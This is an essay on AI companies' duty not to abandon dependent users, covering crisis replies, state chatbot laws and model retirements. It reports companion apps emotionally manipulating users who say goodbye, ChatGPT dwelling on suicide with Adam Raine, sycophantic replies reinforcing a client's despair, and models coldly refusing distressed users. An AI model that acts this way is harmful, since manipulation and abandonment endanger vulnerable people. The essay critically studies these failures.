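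A company's scale lets it look for patterns across a huge number of conversations, which a counsellor can't do, and Lange thinks it must. He thinks a company that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't look has failed in its duty of care, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. He concedes that watching users this closely gives the company even more power over them.

An AI system also has no colleague who has agreed to take Dana on as a client. It can name a clinic or a crisis line, but that would help her little more than the sheet of five names did. A real transfer would require the company to arrange in advance for a human service to accept its users. Until it does, the company has more reason to keep the system useful to Dana while she looks for someone.

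### When the user says goodbye

A duty not to abandon Dana does not give anyone the right to stop her from leaving, just as a doctor may not keep a patient who dismisses him. Erickson (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, arguing that a fiduciary owes loyalty but not an unending commitment. That loyalty forbids the stronger party to serve itself at the other's expense.

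Some companion apps do roughly the opposite. De Freitas and colleagues had an OpenAI model play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with an app, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, and two coders checked the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the share to 31%.

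About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 13% used the language of physical restraint. The audit can't show that the companies planned this. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters that its users create, and some people may want a possessive one. But the company still decides what it allows, and Flourish's result shows that a companion app doesn't have to work this way.

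The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly gave each person one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
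|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times as many messages, though the averages in the table give nearly 16. Both multiples make the effect sound bigger than it is, because people who got the neutral reply hardly wrote anything, and those who got the hint stayed only about 80 seconds longer.

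Their reasons for staying are more troubling than how long they stayed, because curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many replied only to be polite. In another experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. The participants were paid strangers, though, so the experiments can't show how the same replies would affect someone who had confided in a companion for a year.

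The last column suggests that fear of bad publicity would protect users only from clumsy manipulation. People disliked the clinging and grabbing replies, but the hint, which kept them longest, made them no more likely to quit. A company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove the hint.

A plain farewell would be wrong if Dana's message suggested that she was about to kill herself. Trying to keep her talking until she reached help would then be for her sake. But the apps in the audit were answering people who had only said they were logging off.

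### The objection that there is no relationship

A sceptic will say that Dana had a claim on her counsellor because they had a professional relationship, and that nobody has one with software. Some users agree. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) quotes one who values AI because it is always on standby and adds, "So, it's not a relationship". The law also supports the sceptic, as Erickson acknowledges that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. If companies spoke as though they had a professional bond with their users, lonely people might rely on the product even more.

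Erickson replies to the first point that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the system. That seems right, and it avoids the question of whether software can be a friend. Lange adds that people still form expectations of a companion they know is software, because the company designs it to produce them. He imagines a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over months of personal attention and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. The disclaimer doesn't cancel what the adviser's conduct has led the client to expect. This argument is persuasive for companions and therapy chatbots, but much less so for a user who finds AI useful and feels no bond with it. A company probably owes that user little more than any software firm owes a customer.

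The worry about deepening dependence is a good reason to be careful about how companies carry out the duty. Lange would have them remove any commitment they won't stand behind, such as the reply "I'll always be here for you". A company that took the duty seriously would then promise users less, and it could meet most of its obligations without mentioning them in the chat. But it might still advertise that it had accepted a duty of loyalty, which might lead people to trust it more. Neither Lange nor Erickson has evidence on how large that effect would be.

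Lange reports a different objection from the legal scholars Khan and Pozen, who argued in 2019 against treating online platforms as fiduciaries because the platforms' interests conflict with their users' by design, the duty would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and the label might crowd out stronger regulation. Lange answers by limiting his claim to long-running use of AI assistants and by offering it alongside regulation. The conflict of interest remains, and he accepts that current methods struggle to separate what keeps users engaged from what the training rewards. He concludes that a company must stop the conflicted activity if it can't insulate its decisions from the conflicting interest, but few companies would do so voluntarily.

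A company might prefer to avoid the duty by making its chatbot steer away from emotional conversation. Lange allows this for general chatbots, provided the company either designs the system to disengage from companion-like use or accepts the obligations that come with permitting it. Disengaging would be fair on Dana's first evening, much as a counsellor may decline a new caller. After eight weeks, it would leave her without the help she had come to rely on, so a company that chooses this option has to apply it before users become reliant.

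## What the duty requires within a conversation with an AI

A company that owes Dana a duty of non-abandonment meets or fails much of that duty in the few messages after she first types that she has thought about killing herself. Her counsellor left by ending the session, but an AI system can leave her in several other ways, some of them while the conversation continues.

### How a system leaves someone mid-conversation

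The simplest way for an AI to abandon someone within a conversation is to refuse the subject. Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model trained to decline questions about suicide methods may also decline to talk to someone who is desperate. Computer scientists at Brown University describe something similar in *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), where models refused to keep supporting users who disclosed self-harm, substance use or a particular mental disorder.

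A system can also give a user a helpline number and then stop helping. Often a separate program supplies the number. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev, an unofficial copy of material from the AI company Anthropic, the company runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to detect users who may need professional support over suicide or self-harm. Those users see a banner with a helpline, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States or the Samaritans in Britain. The conversation can continue after the banner appears, so showing it amounts to abandonment only if the model also stops helping.

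Sometimes the system keeps answering but its tone changes, because the model has learned a stock reply to distress or because the company's software passes the conversation to another model. After eight weeks of relaxed replies about her divorce, Dana would get three careful, generic sentences. Switching models might still help her if the new one handles a crisis better and can read what she has already written, but the company should tell her about the switch.

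Some AI systems can close a chat. Anthropic lets certain Claude models do this only as a last resort, and directs them not to when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, a user can't add to a closed chat but can start a new one immediately, and can edit and resend earlier messages.

Suspending the account is more drastic, because the user may lose the record and any chance to come back. Companies suspend people for breaking the terms of use, and automatic filters can mistake a disclosure for a breach. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a peer counsellor whose messages often triggered a warning when they described a woman as the abuser. When the counsellor made the abuser a man, the session continued.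 A company that suspends accounts after several such warnings could cut off a victim for describing what happened.

### What practitioners saw

Iftikhar and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on how models behave at these moments. Seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, wrote instructions for models to run CBT sessions. Over 18 months from May 2023, they tried the instructed models on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed them in weekly meetings, which the lead researcher observed. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers built these from public transcripts of people talking to human peer counsellors. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the client's messages and had it write the next reply.

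The researchers sorted the practitioners' complaints into 15 kinds of ethical violation. They called one of these abandonment, where the model denies service and stops responding to a sensitive topic such as depression. The practitioners also saw the opposite error, where a model continued with a problem it should have referred. One peer counsellor found the replies to questions about suicidal thoughts "cold and sometimes dismissive".

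In one simulated session, time-stamped 3:30 a.m., a client writes that days like this are lonely and too depressing. The model replies that it is sorry but can't provide the help the client needs, and that it is important to talk to a mental health professional or a trusted person. It gives no phone number. The client had been talking about rejection, and one psychologist objected that the model had responded with more rejection and wanted it to give a crisis line and explain its limits with compassion. Another thought that, ideally, the client would have gone directly to a person with more training.

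Brown University's *New study* (2025) reported that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The practitioners found these failures repeatedly, but the study gives no rates, so it can't show how often a model abandons a distressed user. The models were also old; the newest were GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3. In the simulated sessions the client could not write back, so the psychologists judged abandonment from a single reply and could not see how the model would have handled the next message, which matters more.

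Newer tests are beginning to cover later messages. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) presents MindEth-Bench, a set of scenarios for checking whether models keep to professional obligations as a conversation develops. Its principles come from Chinese mental health law, clinical guidelines and professional codes. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) grades models' ethical reasoning in simulated counselling from 1 to 5 on each of the five general principles in the American Psychological Association's code. MindEth-Bench is better designed to detect abandonment, because a model could reason well about fidelity to a client and still stop answering her.

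The copy of Anthropic's material reports that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, scored 98.6% on requests involving clear risk. The test measured single replies to single messages, so a model could score almost perfectly and still repeat the same paragraph for the rest of a longer conversation.

### What companies tell their models to do

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In explaining its principles for users under 18, OpenAI writes that its safeguards guide the model to take "extra care" when discussing self-harm and suicide. Read literally, this assumes that the model will discuss them, which counts against a flat refusal. But extra care could mean either a patient conversation or a short reply meant to limit legal risk. Another principle, being transparent with teenagers by setting clear expectations,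 comes closer to what a distressed person needs from a system that can't do everything a counsellor can.

Anthropic's rule on when Claude can end a chat is more specific. The company introduced the ability partly because Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. Like the permission that counselling codes give practitioners to leave a client who threatens them, the rule is meant to protect the one who leaves. It is stricter than the ACA's clause on threats because it makes an exception for users in danger. Claude should therefore keep talking to a drunk, suicidal man even if he has insulted it for an hour.

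The exception covers imminent risk, so it may not protect someone who has thought about suicide for months but has no plan for tonight. If the chat is closed, that person can open a new one immediately, so they lose fairly little. The larger gap is that a rule against closing chats doesn't stop a model from staying in the conversation without helping.

### Whether a telephone number satisfies the law

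Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The statute has no rule about what happens after the notification. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts at "detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation, and it too specifies only a notification.

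A bare referral probably satisfies the California rule. An operator that showed Dana the number and closed the chat would have given the notification, and a closed chat can't produce harmful content. New York's rule leaves more room for argument, because "addressing" someone's suicidal thoughts could mean more than displaying a number, and the legislature wrote that the protocol is not limited to the notification. But users have no right to sue, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

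Injured Californians can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The California statute also leaves other legal duties in place, so an operator that complies with it could still face a negligence claim. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That figure will include Dana's referral whether or not she called the number.

As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) would have required an AI companion to give a referral and "immediately interrupt" any conversation in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, in effect making abandonment compulsory. An amended version of 16 February, from the same session, dropped the interruption and instead required the companion to keep answering with the crisis line's details until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. The quickest way for a user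 to get a normal reply would therefore have been to stop admitting to them.

The final text of Oregon's law drops the repetition. It will require operators to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how the companion provides "additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral. The law doesn't define the intervention, but a companion that gave a crisis line number and did nothing more would not comply. Oregon enacted the law on 31 March (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), and it takes effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

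California has since gone further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives operators a choice when the threat is credible and imminent. They must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that is safe, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to a helpline.

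| Law | Users covered | First response to suicidal thoughts | If the danger continues or grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force) | All | Notification naming a crisis service | Not stated |
| New York, section 1701 (in force) | All | Notification naming a crisis service | Not stated, apart from reasonable efforts at "addressing" it |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (from 2027) | All | Referral with contact details and a link | Additional intervention, based on clinical practice |
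| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Under 18 | Timely support within the service, with a clear referral | If imminent, notice to a parent or a direct connection to a helpline |

Adam's Law could also force an AI companion to abandon a child mid-conversation. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use a companion for only one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and the clause makes no exception for a crisis. A fifteen-year-old who admits to suicidal thoughts 58 minutes into a session could be cut off two minutes later. An operator can reduce the harm by connecting the child to a helpline before the time runs out, but the legislature should have written an exception.

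### What should follow the referral

The duty of non-abandonment forbids leaving a dependent person without needed help, notice or a workable alternative. A crisis line is a workable alternative for Dana only if she can and will use it. Most of the patients in Seoul who accepted a case manager's help still didn't register at a community centre, and a telephone number is a much weaker referral. A company that considers its responsibility over once it has given the number is therefore assuming that the person can and will call, which is often false.

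The system should first tell Dana that it is software and explain what it can and can't do. It can't call anyone for her or check on her tomorrow, and it may misjudge how much danger she is in. If the company may alert a parent or have staff read the conversation, the system should tell her that too. Its limits don't justify refusing the whole subject, since it can still ask what has happened, help her think about the next few hours, and help her write a message to her sister.

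It should then keep talking while it points her towards help. This doesn't mean conducting therapy. A useful conversation at this stage is fairly narrow, covering whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight, whether she has something to hand that she might use, how to put it out of reach, and who could be with her. If she changes the subject to the custody hearing, the system can talk about that for a while and then return to these questions.

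The help also has to be reachable. A helpline number is useless if it is for another country, if nobody answers at that hour, or if the person can't speak without a violent husband hearing. Anthropic's banner draws on a network covering more than 170 countries, which addresses the first problem. The others depend on Dana's circumstances, which the system can learn only by asking. The direct helpline connection in Adam's Law goes further and comes close to a warm handoff.

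Finally, Dana should be able to come back. She might call the line and hang up after waiting twenty minutes, or have a bad conversation with a tired volunteer. She can't come back if the chat has closed, and she has little reason to if the model repeats the same paragraph. The system should continue the conversation whether or not she called, ask what happened, and suggest something else if the call went badly.

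New York has made this last step difficult with young users. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companions from asking minors unsolicited questions about their emotions, and from using anything about a minor's well-being that the system learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. The rule also covers adults whose age the company hasn't checked. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Its purpose is reasonable, because companions use these techniques to deepen attachment. But a companion that follows it can't ask a sixteen-year-old on Tuesday whether she reached the crisis line on Monday. She has to bring it up herself and explain it again. California's law for children handles this better, because it also switches off long-term memory by default but exempts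 information necessary to ensure the child's safety.

### One message, answered twice

Suppose Dana is asking a chatbot about her custody hearing late one night. She types that the children would be better off without her and that she has been thinking about ending it.

In one version, the chatbot tells Dana that it is sorry she feels this way but can't help with this, and that she should call or text 988 or speak to a mental health professional. Dana writes that she doesn't want to call anyone and asks if they can go back to the hearing. The chatbot repeats its reply word for word. She asks whether she has done something wrong, gets the same reply a third time, and closes the app.

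In the other version, the chatbot replies that it is glad she told it and asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight. It says it is a program and can't call anyone for her, but it can keep talking, and people at 988 will answer a call or text now. Dana writes that she doesn't think she would do it tonight, but she can't call because her son is asleep in the next room and the walls are thin. The chatbot suggests texting and offers to help her start the message. It also asks whether there is anything in the house she has thought of using. She mentions some pills and agrees to lock them in the car. She texts 988. Half an hour later she writes that someone answered after a while and that her sister is coming in the morning. Then she asks about the hearing, and the chatbot helps her list what to bring.

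Both chatbots gave Dana the number in their first reply, so both probably satisfied California's rule on referral. The only difference in an operator's annual report might be that the worse one recorded three referrals and the better one recorded one. The better version took a few more messages, which cost the company almost nothing. A real conversation might go less smoothly. Dana might refuse to text anyone, and the chatbot would then have to keep asking about the pills and the sister without any sign that it was working.

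### When staying makes things worse

The argument for a short reply is serious. Someone who gets comfort from a chatbot may feel just well enough not to call a person who could help more. Long conversations can also go badly wrong. According to a press release from the legislators behind Adam's Law, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, six times as often as he did, and presented itself as the only one who could understand his pain. A chatbot that had given him a crisis line number and stopped there would have done him less harm.

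Iftikhar and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. One simulated client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model agreed that this was a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse by reinforcing her belief. A model trained to be agreeable is poorly suited to supporting someone whose own thoughts are hurting her.

These examples are mostly objections to what the systems wrote, since a chatbot can stay with someone without agreeing that life is hopeless or discouraging him from telling his mother. But a company may not be able to build a model that reliably stays without saying such things. If its own tests show that its model gets worse as a crisis conversation goes on, the company should keep the model's part short and connect the user directly to a person. Because it is offering less help itself, it would then owe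 more effort on the handover, and giving the user a phone number and then going silent would not be enough.

Whether a long chat delays human help is harder to settle. It may well leave a user worse off if she would otherwise have called a crisis line, but if she would never have called, it may be the only help she gets that night, and the chatbot might eventually persuade her to text someone. Companies could learn which effect is larger by measuring how many people contact a helpline after different replies, with the helplines' cooperation and the users' consent. California's count of notifications won't show this. Until there is better evidence, the sensible course is to continue the conversation while directing the user towards a human being. If Dana is no nearer to contacting one after an hour, continuing in the same way is probably not helping, and the system should raise the subject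 again more firmly.

The chatbot should stop once somebody else has taken over, such as when Dana is on the phone to a counsellor, and leave the chat open for later. It should also let her go when she wants to leave and is safe. If she asks how many of the pills would kill her, it should refuse to answer but keep talking to her, because it can refuse a request without abandoning the person who made it. If she has already taken them, it should tell her to call an ambulance now and add only short instructions that help her do that.

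A company may also have to suspend a user who is dangerous to other people. Even then, it can check whether he has recently written about suicide, show him a crisis service available where he lives, and give him a way to reach a member of staff. A company can do at least as much as a counsellor, who would still owe a referral letter to a client who had threatened her.

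## What the duty requires when an AI service is changed or withdrawn

Dana's chatbot could get her safely through that night and be gone a month later. The company might retire the model or change its manner, shut down the product, or bar a group of users she belongs to. It might delete the information the system had stored about her, or cut her off because her card had expired.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptions of this kind that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The list is not intended to be exhaustive. The platforms include companion apps, mental-health chatbots, a robot and general assistants such as ChatGPT.

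### How much warning users got

Replika stayed open, but many users felt they had lost their companion. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the app's maker, Luka, then tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role play, a subscriber feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long this would last. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

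*Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) reports that on 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

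On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered a warmer style. But people on the free version couldn't choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of every 100 million users is still 100,000 people. OpenAI named GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the models it had improved in response to feedback, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March. Anyone who had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 had to move again within four weeks of GPT-4o's retirement.

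The companion app Soulmate closed later in 2023. Some of its users had come from Replika after the February change, and Futurism describes how people moved their companions again, to apps such as Paradot and Chai. Children who owned Moxie, a $799 robot, had less chance to move theirs. *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (Axios, 2024) reports that Moxie's maker, Embodied, told customers in December 2024 that the robots would probably stop working within days. A funding round had fallen through, and Moxie could not run without the company's servers. According to *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die* (Jacobs, 2024), Embodied promised parents a guide to telling their children.

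Character.AI instead barred under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, following several lawsuits that accused it of endangering children. The ban took effect on 25 November. Until then, the company limited minors to two hours a day, and afterwards they could still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company planned to estimate age from the kind of character someone chose, which could easily lead it to mistake an adult for a child, so an adult wrongly barred needs a quick way to appeal.

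The largest recent case was in China, where new national rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The same day, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao scrapped their companion features. Qwen closed its feature immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Doubao had more than 8 million such characters in May 2024.

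| Change | Notice | Reason given | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, role play removed, 2023 | None | Unclear to users | Return to the old version after seven weeks, for existing users |
| Moxie, closed, 2024 | Days | Failed funding round | Guide for parents; refunds for purchases in the last 30 days |
| GPT-4o, first withdrawal, 2025 | Too little, by users' account | Arrival of GPT-5 | Model restored for subscribers |
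| Character.AI, minors barred, 2025 | 27 days | Concern about teenagers' use | Old chats to read; image tools |
| GPT-4o, retired from ChatGPT, 2026 | 15 days | Low use, better replacements | Newer models with adjustable tone |
| Doubao, companions ended, 2026 | Under two weeks, then three months to migrate | New national rules | Transfer to a sister app |

Anthropic gave more notice than most of these companies. It shut off access to three Claude 3 models two months after announcing their retirement, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

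Each of these cases involves more than a loss of memory, though Doubao's involves little else. Doubao's servers are not connected to Maoxiang's, and users doubted that a transferred character would be the one they knew. One user, Tang, tried Maoxiang but gave up because of the advertisements and because the AI kept breaking character.

### What the loss does to people

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. The share of negative posts also rose, but it had not risen in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the change was very likely the cause. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, which is worrying even though the base was very low. Reddit posts may overstate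 how badly users as a whole reacted, because the people most unhappy with an update are more likely to post about it.

Researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who imagined the cold companion rated the mourning they expected to feel at 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the company in the scenario also offered a way back to the old version, the rating for the cold companion fell to 39, which was still well above 8.

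Users can experience even an improvement as a loss. In a further experiment with 302 users, the mourning score was 14 with no change, 21 when the companion got better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them. These users were imagining an update and may be poor judges of how they would feel. But the results suggest that a company can't decide whether to warn users about a change by asking its engineers whether the product got better.

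Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, put open-ended questions to 58 users of the AI companion app Soulmate in the days around its closure. Most described the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal, and most coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it elsewhere. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University iSchool. One user, Mike, told her, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life", as Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports. People who answer such a survey probably cared more than those who didn't, so we can't tell from their answers how common this grief is.

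The protest over GPT-4o shows the mixture more clearly. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied posts from the #Keep4o campaign, which began after the August withdrawal. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 40, he's not Rui." But only about 27% of the 1,482 posts showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, and the protest was driven mainly by OpenAI forcing the switch without giving users a choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis of roughly 57,000 posts, found users arguing about notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. Customers might make many of the same complaints about any discontinued product, and a company could have addressed much of this by giving users more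 time and a choice of models.

Do and colleagues studied why some disruptions are worse than others. Across the events they analysed, Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling immediately after the disruption. The increases were largest where the company had removed or heavily restricted the features that sustained the relationship. Reactions were also worse on several measures where support for the transition was poor. The researchers also rated how badly each company had communicated, but their main findings concern the other two factors, perhaps because an announcement does little for users who have nothing to move to.

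Apart from closures and complete loss of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so their results describe disruptions that went badly rather than the average update. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Warning therefore probably helps, though losing an experimental session is much less serious than losing a companion of two years.

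### From professional wills to company duties

A company can't promise to run a product forever, but it can plan for the product's end, as counsellors have to plan for their own deaths.

A company's first duty is to give notice. Most American states require psychiatrists to give 30 days' notice, which seems a fair minimum for a company with no emergency. Of the cases above, only Anthropic's two months and Doubao's migration period exceed it. The notice should give the date, the reason and whether the change is permanent. Uncertainty about whether a companion is really gone can lead to prolonged attempts to get it back, according to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum of research on such endings.

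Companies update their systems too often to give 30 days' warning of every change, and they shouldn't try. In the experiment with the cold companion, people whose companion had not changed mourned more (16 against 8) when the company offered a way back, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. A sensible threshold is whether a long-standing user would notice that the system treats them differently. A faster reply doesn't meet this threshold, but a companion that stops flirting does, and one that becomes much more formal might. When a change meets it, the company should keep the old version available for a while unless that version is dangerous.

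Users then need a closing period in which the system still works normally. The company should stop selling subscriptions when that period starts. Latin Times reports that Embodied refunded only people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, so a family that had paid $799 just before then got nothing back. The company should also consider its users when it chooses the last day. OpenAI retired GPT-4o the day before Valentine's Day, although some users thought of the model as a partner and waiting another week would have cost very little.

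Users should be able to export their history in a readable form and delete what the company holds. This is the closest equivalent to passing on a client's records, but a transcript preserves only part of what the user has lost. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) suggests that people recognise a particular AI by its voice or appearance, its usual character, and its shared past with them, and that some details matter much more than others. The theory is about robots and is still untested. If it is right, an export should include the character's settings and the memories the user considers important, and the company should admit that the result may not feel the same. For someone like Dana, who wants advice about a custody hearing, the transcript alone may be enough.

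The company also owes more to users who are in danger. Suppose Dana had written about suicide the week before her chatbot closed. The company would have a record of it, but a staff member who read it to help her would be intruding on something she told a machine in private. The company could instead offer every user a person to talk to, and use an automatic check only to postpone the closing date for people recently in crisis. It could also tell a helpline beforehand to expect more calls. In 2023, Reddit moderators, who were not responsible for Replika, had to post suicide hotline links themselves.

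Insolvency is the hardest case to plan for because the company runs out of money when it needs to fund an orderly closing. Embodied began looking for another firm to take over its Moxie robot only as it was closing, and it called the outcome "uncertain", according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. A company could name a successor in advance, as a counsellor does in a professional will, and keep the money for a closing period in a separate account that its creditors can't reach. If it had 50,000 users who each cost $2 a month to serve (invented figures), a two-month closing period would cost $200,000, or $4 a user, which is small compared with the $19.99 a month that Replika charged. A robot maker could also leave its software with a third party that would release it if the company failed, so that owners could run their robots without the company's servers. A successor should get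 a user's conversations only if the user agrees.

Unpaid subscriptions need a gentler version of the same treatment, and the social workers' rule on unpaid fees is a good model. A company could warn Dana before a payment lapses, keep her history for some months, and leave her a basic free version. It should not lock her out in the middle of a crisis. Its companion should not plead with her to renew, because that would use her attachment to collect fees.

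### What the law requires so far

China has the clearest law. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures that took effect in July. A provider that ends a service must tell users in advance, or promptly publish a notice if it can't. It must let users copy and delete their chat history, and it is responsible for safety during upgrades and closure as well as ordinary operation.

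These rules are a start, but they leave much out. The full text, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets no minimum notice period, so one day might be enough. It does not require a closing period, a replacement or money set aside. It covers only services that offer continuing emotional interaction and excludes work assistants and question-answering systems, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that it owes nothing when it retires a model. The notice rule applies when a provider stops providing the service, and a company that makes a companion act coldly, as Luka did, has not obviously done that. The usual fine for a serious breach is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is small for a company the size of ByteDance.

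The measures also forbid services that induce emotional dependence, and they led to the closures by Doubao and Qwen. Regulators published them on 10 April, three months before they took effect, so the companies had time to prepare their users. Tang heard about the rules in May and worried, but she did not receive Doubao's official notice until early July. A regulator that gives companies three months to comply could require them to give users some of that time as notice.

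### When the product is doing harm

The professional codes require a practitioner to stop when continued service is harming the client. A company that believes its AI companion is injuring people has the same reason to stop, and no duty of non-abandonment should require it to continue the service. China's rules require a provider that finds a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service.

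Character.AI had a strong case of this kind. The lawsuits alleged that its app had played a role in teenagers' suicides, and a company that can't tell which of its young users are in danger may reasonably bar all of them. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) call Character.AI's ban much needed but also count it among the safety measures that caused harm. Before the ban took effect, the Berkeley bioethicist Jodi Halpern warned that young people might hurt themselves if they had to detach too quickly (KQED, *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

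A counsellor who stops because the work is harming the client still owes the client a proper ending. For a company, the difficult question is how long that ending should take. Suppose a sudden stop would lead to 12 serious injuries among a company's young users and a gradual one would lead to fewer, but each extra week the product runs would also injure some of them. The figures in the table are all invented, and each cell gives the total number of injuries.

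| Injuries the product causes each week | Stop at once | Two weeks | Four weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.5, after removing the worst features | 12 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

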